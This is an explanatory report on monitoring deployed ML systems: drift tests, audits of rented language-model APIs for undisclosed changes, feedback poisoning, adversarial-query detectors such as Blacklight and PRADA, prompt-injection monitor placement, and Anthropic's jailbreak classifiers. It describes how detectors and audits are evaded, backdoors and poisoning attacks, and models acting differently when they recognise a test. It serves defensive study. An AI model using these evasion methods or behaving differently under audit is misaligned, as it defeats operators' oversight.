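Statistical drift tests work well for a single number, but a small photograph contains thousands. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of reducing images to fewer numbers before testing them. They simulated shifts in standard datasets of handwritten digits and small colour photographs by adding noise, rotating images, removing examples of one class or inserting adversarial examples. The best method overall ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the probability that an ordinary classifier assigned to each class, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests. A team that already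 has a classifier can therefore use it to detect drift with little extra work.

The method's detection rate depended heavily on how many images the researchers had altered:

| Share of images altered | 100 live images | 1,000 live images | 10,000 live images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

When adversarial examples were the only source of shift, the method detected it in 43 per cent of trials with 100 images and in 90 per cent with 10,000. However, at least a tenth of the images in each trial were adversarial, and the researchers had made them with a simple technique that wasn't designed to evade the test. Rabanser and colleagues said they were not offering a defence against worst-case attacks. Many different images produce the same class probabilities, so an attacker could in principle change the images without changing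 the probabilities being tested.

Some of the detected shifts were harmless. One test found a difference between two sets of photographs showing objects from different angles, but the classifier was equally accurate on both. Another found a difference between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had treated for years as samples from the same population. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. On a busy service, a test has so much data that even tiny differences become statistically significant, so an alert may be weak evidence of a problem.

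### Testing every day

A false-positive rate of 5 per cent applies to each test, so a team that ran an independent test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year and have a 51 per cent chance of at least one in the first fortnight. Stricter tests would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real changes.

Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed a sequential test, which a team can check as often as it likes. They also chose to test for a rise in the model's error rate instead of for any change in the data. It works as follows:

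1. The team measures the model's errors on a labelled reference sample and calculates an upper limit for its true error rate.
2. It chooses a tolerance, such as five percentage points.
3. As correct answers arrive, it calculates a lower limit for the average error rate since monitoring began, using a formula that remains valid however often it looks.
4. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

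The team sets in advance the maximum chance, such as 5 per cent, that the test will ever raise an alarm if the average error rate never rises beyond the tolerance. In a simulation with this maximum set at 10 per cent, a conventional limit stayed within the maximum when the researchers checked the data once, but quickly exceeded it when they recalculated the limit as data arrived. The sequential limit stayed within the maximum in both cases.

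They also trained a classifier on clean handwritten digits and gave it distorted ones in batches of 50. Only one of the distortions they tried, shifting the digits sideways or vertically, consistently raised the error rate by more than their 10-point tolerance. To a person, this arguably looks like the least harmful distortion. A test for any change in the data could have raised alarms for the other distortions too.

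Because the test tracks the average since monitoring began, a long quiet period can conceal a later attack. Suppose a model has an error rate of 2 per cent for 300 days, and an attack then raises it to 12 per cent. With a tolerance of five points, the average would take another 300 days to pass 7 per cent, even without statistical uncertainty. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and responding to the first alarm, which remedies this but weakens the guarantee. If each test has at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 steps.

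The test also needs correct answers, so if these arrive a month late, the alarm will be at least a month late too.

An overall error rate can also hide an attack on one group. In the gift-card example, accuracy over all payments fell by about two points, while accuracy on gift cards fell from 99 to 60 per cent. Dolin and colleagues recommend testing whether the relation between the inputs and the model's errors has changed, which can reveal such local problems. However, they consider gradual decline in small groups an open problem. They argue for statistical testing but do not measure experimentally how well it works, and their paper excludes language models.

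### Estimating errors without labels

A monitoring team that can't wait for correct answers can estimate a model's errors instead, although no method works in every case. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to predict where the first would make large errors. The monitoring team then uses a sequential test like the one above to track the share of live inputs with high predicted errors.

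To test this, they removed part of the training data from four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire, so that the main model did badly on certain groups. They then reintroduced those groups as live data. The second model predicted the size of errors poorly, explaining less than 30 per cent of the variation, but it still found between 40 and 90 per cent of the inputs with large errors. Usually fewer than a quarter of its flags were mistaken, though this sometimes reached 40 per cent.

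This is useful when the model's weak spots are known and more inputs begin to fall into them. It would probably miss the gift-card gang, because the second model learned from old payments that gift-card purchases were easy to judge. The false-alarm guarantee also holds only if wrongly flagged inputs do not become more common in live use. Violations were small in the realistic settings tested, but an attacker could cause a large one by sending many harmless inputs that look difficult.

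Newer methods try to separate harmful from harmless changes more precisely. The method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks disagreement between models, and its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data changes. The algorithms in *WATCH* (2025) adapt to mild input drift and classify a harmful change as either concept drift or inputs far outside the earlier range. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimates how much performance a team would recover by repairing each fault it has found. If the estimate shows that repairing a broken data feed would restore nearly all the lost accuracy, an attack is a less likely explanation. None of these methods identifies an attacker, since "harmful" here means only that the model makes more errors.

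### Has somebody changed the model?

In the cases so far, the model stayed the same while its data changed. When a customer rents a model, the provider can also change the model itself without notice. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes between changing how a model is delivered, such as by adding safety filters or altering default settings, and replacing the model while keeping its name. It cites large differences between the answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave in March and June 2023. Their provider never disclosed when or how it had updated them.

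The customer can send the same prompts at two times and compare the answers. A language model's answers vary even when nobody has changed it, so the comparison again needs a two-sample test. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they had the same token (a word or part of a word). If the service still runs the original model, its answers should match a reference sample about as closely as the reference answers match one another. Answers that match clearly less well between the two samples than within them indicate a change.

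The researchers tried the test on models they had watermarked or quantized (stored with less precise weights to save money). With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, it had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. It detected changes much less often when the weights had 16-bit precision, a fairly mild reduction. It also detected additional training more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

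In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where customers reach a model) that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave different answers from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Undisclosed changes were therefore common, but they aren't evidence of attacks, since a provider might quantize a model to cut costs or set it up incorrectly.

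*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheaper test that uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. The test sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and repeats this several times. It averages each token's log probabilities before and after a possible change, then uses a permutation test to check whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain.

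They compared the new test with Gao and colleagues' test on 290 altered versions of five small models. They measured AUC, here the probability that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. The new test scored 0.915 and the older one 0.670. Running the new test hourly for a year would cost $0.14, against $146 for the older one. All the methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of training that adds a small number of new weights. Only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log probabilities.

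An hourly test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year, so the customer also needs a sequential version or a much stricter threshold. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a sequential test based on betting. The software starts with an imaginary £1 and, on each new prompt, bets that two models will behave differently. It raises an alarm if its money reaches £20. If the models differ by no more than an agreed tolerance, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5 per cent.

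These tests can provide evidence of tampering. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), a similar test reliably detected hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules, but it missed 8-bit quantization of two models.

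A change test can also detect some backdoors before anyone knows the trigger, because adding a backdoor through ordinary training also alters answers to unrelated prompts. It would miss the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, as well as a provider that recognised the test and sent only those prompts to the original model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines such evasion, along with providers that substitute another model for a random share of requests. Even without evasion, a pass covers only the prompts in the test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, cautions against treating a pass as proof that the reseller provides the real model.

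A customer may not care about small changes in wording and might prefer to test for changes in safety-related behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test for such changes. When the test finds no drift, its results include how large a drift could have gone undetected. In the paper's experiments, a single overall score would have missed a change confined to particular kinds of behaviour. Most of the drift also disappeared when the model wrote a few hundred tokens of reasoning before its answer, so a customer should test a model with the settings the customer uses in practice. The test can't detect drift in a model that recognises the test and behaves differently during it.

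None of the tests can tell a legitimate update from a malicious one, so the customer also needs the provider's records. Over four months of monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues found likely changes at a rate of about 2.2 a year per endpoint at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at another, Chutes. At such rates, a customer with a few endpoints could reasonably ask the provider to explain every change. A change that matches a signed release record is probably legitimate, but the customer should treat one that the provider cannot explain as a possible incident.

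### Poisoning through live feedback

Many services retrain their models on data from their own users, as the spam filter did, which gives those users a chance to poison the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user could alter a language model for everyone using only prompts and votes on its answers. The model's answers vary, so the attacker can wait for a harmful one and vote for it. When the developer trains the model on the votes, that answer becomes more likely. In the experiments, the attack inserted invented facts and false financial news into the model and made it more likely to write insecure code.

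Each vote is valid, and one user's votes would hardly move a drift statistic. A larger campaign could avoid detection by moving slowly if the team keeps updating its reference window. Suppose an attacker shifts one percentage point of a filter's training data from the first bin to the third every week, starting from the shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 used earlier. The PSI between one week and the next never exceeds 0.0007, but against a fixed reference window it passes 0.1 in the thirteenth week. A fixed window would also raise an alert for three months of legitimate change, but a team that uses only a moving window may never get an alert.

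Tracking the error rate may not reveal an attack, because the attacker may supply the labels used to calculate it. If a spammer's accounts mark his messages "not spam" and the filter learns to deliver them, its measured accuracy rises. The sequential test needs labels from people the attacker does not control, such as staff who read a random sample of messages.

Attackers can exploit drift detectors. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that an attacker can inject false drift while the real data is stable, causing a false alarm that may trigger automatic retraining. The paper also describes attacks that slow or prevent a model's adaptation to real drift.

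Other theoretical work limits the damage from an attack instead of detecting it. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) aims to certify how well a model withstands an attacker who watches it learn and chooses each poisoned example accordingly, including examples that avoid an outlier detector. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) classifies attackers by how often they poison the data, how much they change each time, and whether they shift the data's average or only make the data more variable. A monitor that tracked only averages would miss the last kind. There is less evidence from complete systems. *Online AutoML* (2026), which concerns software that automatically selects and retrains models on live data, describes the security of such systems against poisoning as little studied.

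A team can't tell poisoning from natural drift by the size of the change alone. Suppose the spam filter starts to deliver far more messages from one sender. The team pauses retraining and keeps a copy of the data. It can then train a classifier to separate old votes from new ones and read the examples that the classifier separates most clearly, which Rabanser and colleagues found useful for understanding a shift. If these come from 300 accounts opened in the same week, the team can retrain the filter twice, with and without their votes. The filter trained with the votes might deliver 90 of the sender's last 100 messages, while the one trained without them might deliver four. This would show that these accounts' votes caused the change, but a popular new newsletter could produce the same result if its publisher had asked subscribers to mark it "not spam". The team would still have to read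 the messages and check who opened the accounts.

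## Experiments on detecting adversarial inputs and suspicious query patterns

A criminal who adjusts his payment until a bank's fraud model accepts it would barely move a drift statistic, because he sends only a few dozen requests among millions. To catch him, the bank needs a detector that examines each request separately or one that links his requests. Researchers have tested such detectors since the late 2010s, mostly on image classifiers, where they can easily alter an input and measure the change exactly.

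### Simplifying an input and comparing predictions

An adversarial example often relies on fine details that a person would not notice. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested a detector that compares the classifier's predictions for an image and for a copy with less detail. The copy is made by reducing the number of colour levels or by giving each pixel the median value of its neighbours. If the two predictions differ by more than a threshold, the detector flags the image.

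Suppose a classifier receives an altered photograph of a stop sign and assigns probabilities of 0.90 to "speed limit", 0.08 to "stop" and 0.02 to "give way". For a smoothed copy of the photograph, it assigns 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. The detector adds the absolute differences (0.75, 0.72 and 0.03) to get a score of 1.50 on a scale from 0 to 2. An unaltered photograph would usually score near 0. If the detector compares the photograph with several copies, each simplified in a different way, it uses the highest score.

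Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only harmless images, choosing a value that no more than 5 per cent of them exceeded. They then tested the detector on up to eleven attacks per dataset, none of which was designed to evade it. They calculated detection rates only on images that had fooled the classifier.

| Images | Attacks detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.15% | 3.98% |
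| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 85.94% | 8.33% |

Detection rates for individual attacks varied widely around these averages. On the small photographs, the detector caught only 21 per cent of examples from one of the oldest and simplest attacks, but all of those from some newer ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that the older attack makes larger changes, which survive the simplification. Detection also fell at stricter thresholds, to 62 per cent of attacks on the small photographs at a false-positive rate of 1.28 per cent.

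A similar method could work for payments. The bank might round the amount to the nearest £50 and the time to the nearest hour, then score the payment again. If the score jumps from 0.74 to 0.88, the model's approval depended on small details, as one would expect if somebody had tried variations until the model approved one. Honest payments near a rounding boundary could jump too, so the bank would have to measure how often that happens.

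### Distance from the training data inside the model

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called features. Images of the same class usually have similar features in the later layers, even if their pixels differ greatly. An operator can run the training images through the model and record the average features for each class. A detector then measures how far each new input's features are from the average for its predicted class. The Mahalanobis distance, which OWASP recommends for tabular data, is one suitable measure.

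For example, if nearly all the training photographs of stop signs lie within 12 units of their average, an image that the model labels "stop" is suspicious if it lies 25 units away. An attack that pushes an image just across the border between two classes may leave it with features that are not typical of either class. But an unaltered photograph of a stop sign half covered in snow might also lie 25 units away.

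The check needs only one run of the model, so it takes less computation than feature squeezing, but most customers who rent a model can't use it. The operator must also refit the detector after retraining the model, because the features change. *GraphRectify* (2026) presents a way to transfer a detector from one network to another. Its review of earlier work concludes that a model's internal values contain useful signs of an attack beyond its final confidence.

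A more recent method uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values down into many features, only a few of which are active for any input. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests this method on models that process both images and text. The researchers set the detection threshold to give a false-positive rate of 2 per cent on clean images, then measured precision on a test set in which half the images were adversarial. With that mix, a detector that caught every attack would have a precision of 98 per cent, but its precision would be far lower on a service where attacks are rare.

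### Checking for backdoor triggers

An attacker might poison a traffic-sign model so that it labels any sign with a small yellow square as "speed limit". Because the square outweighs everything else in the image, the operator can check for such triggers at runtime by blending each incoming image with, say, 50 unrelated images and running the model on every blend. The blends of an ordinary image should produce a variety of labels. If 48 of the 50 still produce "speed limit", the image probably contains a trigger.

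Feature squeezing flags inputs whose predictions change too easily, while this check flags those whose predictions hardly change, so an operator who ran only one could entirely miss the kind of attack the other detects.

Blending may destroy a trigger that consists of a faint pattern across the whole image, so the check could miss it. The cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues would probably go undetected too, because even a small alteration could deactivate the trigger, and the model would then classify the image like any other. Checking an image also takes fifty extra runs of the model, or 50 million a day on a service with a million daily queries, so an operator might check only a sample, or only the images that lead to important decisions.

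### What a fair test includes

Later tests with adaptive attackers overturned many early results for detectors that judge one input at a time, so those figures are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers now expect any new detector to be tested against adaptive attackers.

*USAD* (2026) describes a typical version of the test. The attacker has full access to the classifier and the detector, and searches for changes, within a per-pixel limit, that increase the classifier's error while reducing the detector's score. Few real attackers know this much, but a detector that passes the test does not depend on secrecy.

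*Learning to Verify* (2026) is a particularly informative recent evaluation because it attacked each competing detector through that detector's own score. Its own detector, set to a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and trained partly on attacks designed to evade it, missed 53.8 per cent of attacks in one test. Without that training, it missed 99.8 per cent and its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.01, which means it rated nearly every adversarial image as more normal than the harmless images. The trained version outperformed every other detector in the comparison, so missing about half of the attacks seems to be a good result by current standards.

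A detection rate means little without knowing how much the attacker was allowed to change the input. In a small adaptive test on handwritten digits, Xu and colleagues found that an attacker who could change the pixels without limit evaded feature squeezing in 68 per cent of attempts, but often produced images that no longer looked like digits. Within a commonly used limit, the attacker succeeded in at most 1 per cent of attempts.

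A fair test also includes attacks that the detector did not see in training. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on one attack and tested it on four others without retraining. It also measured the extra running time and tested attacks that targeted the detector, and this combination is useful to an operator deciding whether to install it.

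When testing a detector, the choice of harmless inputs matters as much as the choice of attacks. Xu and colleagues measured each false-positive rate on only about 450 to 550 harmless images, too few to distinguish a rate of 0.1 per cent from zero. Testing a detector for production use requires far more harmless inputs, and they should resemble what customers send.

For other kinds of data, the altered input must also remain usable, since a malicious program still has to run and a fraudulent payment still has to buy something. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025), which concerns classifiers of network traffic, warns that defences often fail in practice because real attackers work under different conditions, without access to the model's internals. Tests should therefore cover attackers who can only send queries as well as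 those with full knowledge of the model.

### Looking for patterns in an account's queries

An attacker who cannot see inside a model usually has to experiment on it, which can take many queries. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports tests of a hardened malware classifier in which two attacks averaged 1,923 and 2,847 queries and succeeded in 19 and 24 per cent of cases. A detector that stores earlier queries would have had many chances to notice these two attacks, but a third averaged only 38 queries and succeeded in 31.5 per cent of cases.

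Detectors of this kind are called stateful. They typically store past queries, measure how similar a new query is to the stored ones, and apply a threshold to that similarity, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) uses stored queries to detect model extraction. An attacker who lacks enough real images often generates artificial ones at controlled distances from one another. An honest customer's images vary more naturally, and the distances between them roughly follow a normal distribution. PRADA measures the distance from each new image to the closest stored image with the same predicted class. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 when the remaining distances are normally distributed.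 It raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold.

With a threshold of 0.96, PRADA detected three extraction attacks on a handwritten-digit model after 120, 130 and 5,560 queries, with no false alarms. The attack detected after 5,560 queries began with 5,000 random images and copies neural networks slowly. On a traffic-sign model, a threshold of 0.87 produced no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught all four but caused many false alarms on sequences of photographs simulating a car's approach to a sign. Juuti and colleagues concluded that the right threshold depends on how customers use the model.

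*D-ADD* (2025) states that PRADA's assumption fits attackers who mix real and artificial images. An attacker who sends only real photographs from another collection might therefore go undetected.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) tried to detect attackers while they were still making an adversarial example. A separate neural network converts each query into 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images, such as a photograph and a slightly rotated copy, get similar numbers. The detector flags a query if its average distance from the 50 closest stored queries from the same account is below a threshold.

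Chen and colleagues ran two standard attacks on a classifier of small photographs. The attacks needed an average of 14,720 and 325,200 queries to produce one adversarial image and triggered 288 and 6,377 detections, respectively, or about one every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can flag anything and clears its store after each detection, so it flagged these attacks almost as soon as it could. If the operator closed the account after each detection, an attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce a single adversarial image.

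Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1 per cent of the training images if one customer submitted them all in random order. An honest customer who submitted all 50,000 images would therefore be flagged about 50 times, and each flag could lead to the account being closed. The researchers acknowledge that a lower rate may be necessary in practice.

Stateful detectors can't catch transfer attacks, so Chen and colleagues suggest combining their detector with a model trained to resist them.

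### Blacklight's fingerprints

Comparing full images takes too long on a busy service. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, found that comparing one large photograph with a million others took 23 minutes on a server. Their system, Blacklight, compares short fingerprints instead. A toy image of eight pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 255, is enough to show how it works:

1. **Reduce the precision.** Blacklight groups brightness values into steps of 50, so 0 to 49 becomes 0, 50 to 99 becomes 1, and so on. The image 12, 60, 61, 130, 210, 215, 90, 30 becomes 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 1, 0. An attacker's next query is 14, 58, 63, 127, 212, 211, 93, 55, which becomes 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 1, 1. Only the last value differs.
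2. **Hash overlapping segments.** Blacklight takes every run of three neighbouring values, adds a secret value called a salt, and converts the result into a number with a one-way hash function. The same segment always gives the same number, but nobody can easily work backwards from the number to the segment.
3. **Keep the largest hashes.** The four largest numbers form the fingerprint. An attacker who does not know the salt can't predict which segments these will come from.
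4. **Compare fingerprints.** Blacklight flags the new query if it shares more than two of its four hashes with any stored fingerprint.

| Pixels | First image | Hash | Second image | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0, 1, 1 | 417 | 0, 1, 1 | 417 |
| 2–4 | 1, 1, 2 | 938 | 1, 1, 2 | 938 |
| 3–5 | 1, 2, 4 | 256 | 1, 2, 4 | 256 |
| 4–6 | 2, 4, 4 | 871 | 2, 4, 4 | 871 |
| 5–7 | 4, 4, 1 | 604 | 4, 4, 1 | 604 |
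| 6–8 | 4, 1, 0 | 733 | 4, 1, 1 | 182 |

The first fingerprint is 938, 871, 733, 604 and the second is 938, 871, 604, 417. They share three hashes, so Blacklight flags the second query. The real system uses segments of 20 or 50 values, keeps 50 hashes, and flags a query that shares more than 25 with an earlier one.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image classifiers. It detected every attack before it succeeded, usually within two to seven queries, although one slower method took 19 to 48. The false-positive rate was below 0.1 per cent. When Blacklight rejected each query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. In the same test on small photographs, Chen and colleagues' detector flagged fewer than 2 per cent of the attack queries because it kept clearing its store. When the attacker continued from new accounts, at least 78 per cent of the attacks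 eventually succeeded against that detector.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) report in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that attackers later evaded several stateful detectors, including Blacklight, by adapting their queries.

### Storage, privacy and split accounts

All three systems need a manageable amount of storage. Chen and colleagues' system stores 256 numbers per query, which take 512 bytes, so 10.8 million queries need 5.5 gigabytes. A Blacklight fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, or 1.6 gigabytes for a million queries. PRADA stores images, but only those that differ enough from the ones it already has. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes 1 to 30 megabytes per customer, which would be up to 300 gigabytes for 10,000 customers.

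Stored images are also a privacy risk, particularly if customers submit medical scans or identity documents. Chen and colleagues give this as one reason to store the 256 numbers instead of the image. Blacklight's salted hashes reveal even less, and the operator can delete them and change the salt every day. Hashing would protect payment records less well, because a short segment of a payment record has far fewer possible values than a segment of a photograph. A thief who had both the hashes and the salt could try them all.

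Once query records are deleted, an attacker's new queries can't be compared with the earlier ones. Even so, Li and colleagues estimated that the fastest of their five attacks would take about three years if it paused after every rejection until the next daily reset. Short retention is less suited to detecting model extraction, because a rival can spread queries over months, and no two need to be similar.

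PRADA examines one account at a time, as does the detector by Chen and colleagues. Juuti and colleagues accept that an attacker with enough accounts can circumvent PRADA. Chen and colleagues instead use the number of accounts needed to measure the cost of an attack. If each account required a £1 phone number, their cheaper attack would cost £288, which might deter a prankster but not a fraud gang.

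Grouping queries by internet address would not solve the problem, since an office or mobile network can put thousands of people behind one address. PRADA would combine all their images into one distribution, which might no longer resemble a bell curve, and blocking the address would cut off everyone who shares it.

Blacklight compares queries across all accounts, so splitting them among several accounts does not help an attacker. But this can also cause false alarms, because thousands of honest people may submit the same popular photograph on the same day. The operator could return the stored answer for exact copies, which would give an attacker no new information, but cropped or recompressed copies would still cause false alarms.

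### Results at a million queries a day

Suppose a service receives a million queries a day from 10,000 accounts. If the published false-positive rates held there, the detectors would produce the following numbers of false alerts:

| Detector | Published false-positive rate | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Verify* | 5% of images | 50,000 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* | 2% of images (target) | 20,000 |
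| Xu and colleagues, stricter threshold, small photographs | 1.28% of images | 12,800 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.1% of queries | 1,000 |
| Li and colleagues | Below 0.1% of queries | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Juuti and colleagues, traffic signs, threshold of 0.90 | 0.6% of blocks of 50 queries | 120 |

The first three detectors would be useless for alerting analysts. If ten of the million queries were hostile, the *Learning to Verify* detector would catch four or five of them and raise 50,000 false alerts. It could still trigger an automatic response that uses few resources, such as asking the customer for a second photograph or sending the image to a slower model. An operator might accept this for 5 per cent of images, provided the response does not repeat the same mistake.

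Blacklight's results are more likely to hold up, at least against attackers who have not adapted to it. On large photographs, one of the attacks needed a median of about 12,600 queries, and Blacklight flagged 98 per cent of them. The operator could therefore ignore isolated flags and alert an analyst only when, say, 20 flagged queries resemble one another. Chance matches between unrelated photographs would rarely form such a group, although copies of a popular photograph or images from a fixed security camera easily could.

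Lee and colleagues address the camera problem. An attacker chooses each query in response to the model's previous answers, so the model's scores follow a pattern over time. The scores for successive camera frames should not depend on earlier answers in this way. Their detector groups similar queries, then checks each group's scores for such a pattern. It detected up to 100 per cent of attacks with a false-positive rate of at most 6 per cent, compared with 97 and 42 per cent for an earlier system. The 42 per cent is hundreds of times the rate that Li and colleagues measured for Blacklight on ordinary test images, so false-positive rates evidently depend heavily on the test's traffic and settings. If even the 6 per cent rate applied to each account's daily queries, an analyst would receive 600 false alerts a day, which is too many.

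A small team might manage PRADA's 120 alerts, but that figure comes from a few simulated customers. On the digit model, PRADA raised no false alarms in 1,800 blocks of queries. Even if the blocks were independent, that result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17 per cent, or 33 false alerts a day. This estimate would also apply only to customers who behave like the simulated ones.

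None of these figures transfers directly to the bank's fraud model. Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA only on images, though they say it could work on other data with a suitable distance measure, and they suggest one for malware. Two unrelated photographs almost never match closely, because each contains thousands of pixel values. A payment has only a few dozen fields, and a shop that sells a £9.99 subscription sends nearly identical payments all day, so similarity alone would be a poor sign of an attack on the bank's model. Near-identical payments with steadily falling scores would be a more promising sign, but the bank would have to test this on its own traffic.

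## Experiments on detectors for language models and agents

Blacklight can link two photographs because their pixels nearly match. Text is harder to match because an attacker can completely reword an instruction without changing its meaning. Most detectors for language models are therefore language models themselves, or small classifiers attached to one, trained on examples of hostile text. Some detect prompt injection, in which the user is usually the victim. Others detect jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and writes prompts that get the model to break its developer's safety rules, usually to obtain forbidden information.

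### Where a monitor can sit

In the earlier example of the email assistant, a monitor's position affects what it can detect. A monitor on the prompt receives only the manager's harmless request for a summary, and a monitor on the output receives only an ordinary summary. A monitor on retrieved text receives the hidden instruction to forward ten invoices before the assistant acts on it. A monitor that reads the model's activations, the internal values the model computes while processing text, may also detect the instruction. A monitor on tool calls receives a request to forward ten invoices, which the assistant has permission to do. A monitor on the whole session can compare that action with the manager's request.

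| Position | What the monitor receives | Main cost | Closest framework text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's request | One check per request | NCSC guideline on logging prompts |
| Retrieved text and tool results | Emails, web pages, database records | A check for every item the agent reads | MITRE's guardrails entry (M0020) |
| Activations | The model's internal values | Very little computing, but access to the model | UK Code, provision 12.3 |
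| Output | The reply, sometimes with the request | Checks throughout the reply | NIST's output filtering control (SI-15) |
| Tool calls | Tool, arguments and result | A delay before each action | MITRE's telemetry entry (M0024); CSF outcome DE.CM-09 |
| Whole session | All the steps in order | Storage, and often a late alert | NIST's log review control (AU-6); CSF outcome DE.AE-03 |

Many of these monitors block what they flag, which makes them preventive controls as well. A blocked request still counts towards detection if the operator logs it and somebody investigates accounts that trigger many blocks. The log should include the monitor's score, threshold and version, for the same reason that a spam filter's log should. Megas and colleagues suggest logging, among other things, whether the response complied with policy, and an output classifier's result would supply this.

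### Anthropic's input and output classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of monitors that Anthropic built around its Claude models to stop jailbreaks. The researchers begin with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. In their chemistry example, the list permits explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with buying restricted ones. A language model then writes sample requests and replies for each category, which the researchers vary by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks.

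The developer trains two classifiers on the results. The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier updates its score after every token of the reply and stops the reply if the score passes a threshold, so a user can start reading before the model has finished. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and repeats the process.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it and offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None got answers to all ten, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did, so this result doesn't apply to a system that people could comfortably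 use.

One apparent success in that test was due to the surrounding software rather than the classifiers. The software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. An organisation that plants test attacks should therefore check both that an alert appears and that it has the intended effect.

The researchers then trained a more practical version that covered chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks excluded from the training data, the guarded model refused more than 95 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. On production traffic from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points. They increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

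In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to make the system use less compute and harder to jailbreak. They replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that judges the reply together with the request, because a reply can look harmless by itself. They then added a small classifier that screened every exchange and passed suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final system, a probe that reads the language model's activations does the screening.

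| System | Laboratory: serious jailbreaks found | Production: requests refused | Added compute, older design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The last column compares the classifiers with one another, not with the model they guard. If the older design used 23.7 per cent as much computing as the model, as in 2025, the final system would use a little under 1 per cent.

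The laboratory counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the oldest and newest designs were equally weak, the newest would still have at most one serious jailbreak about 15 per cent of the time by chance. Skilled testers outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

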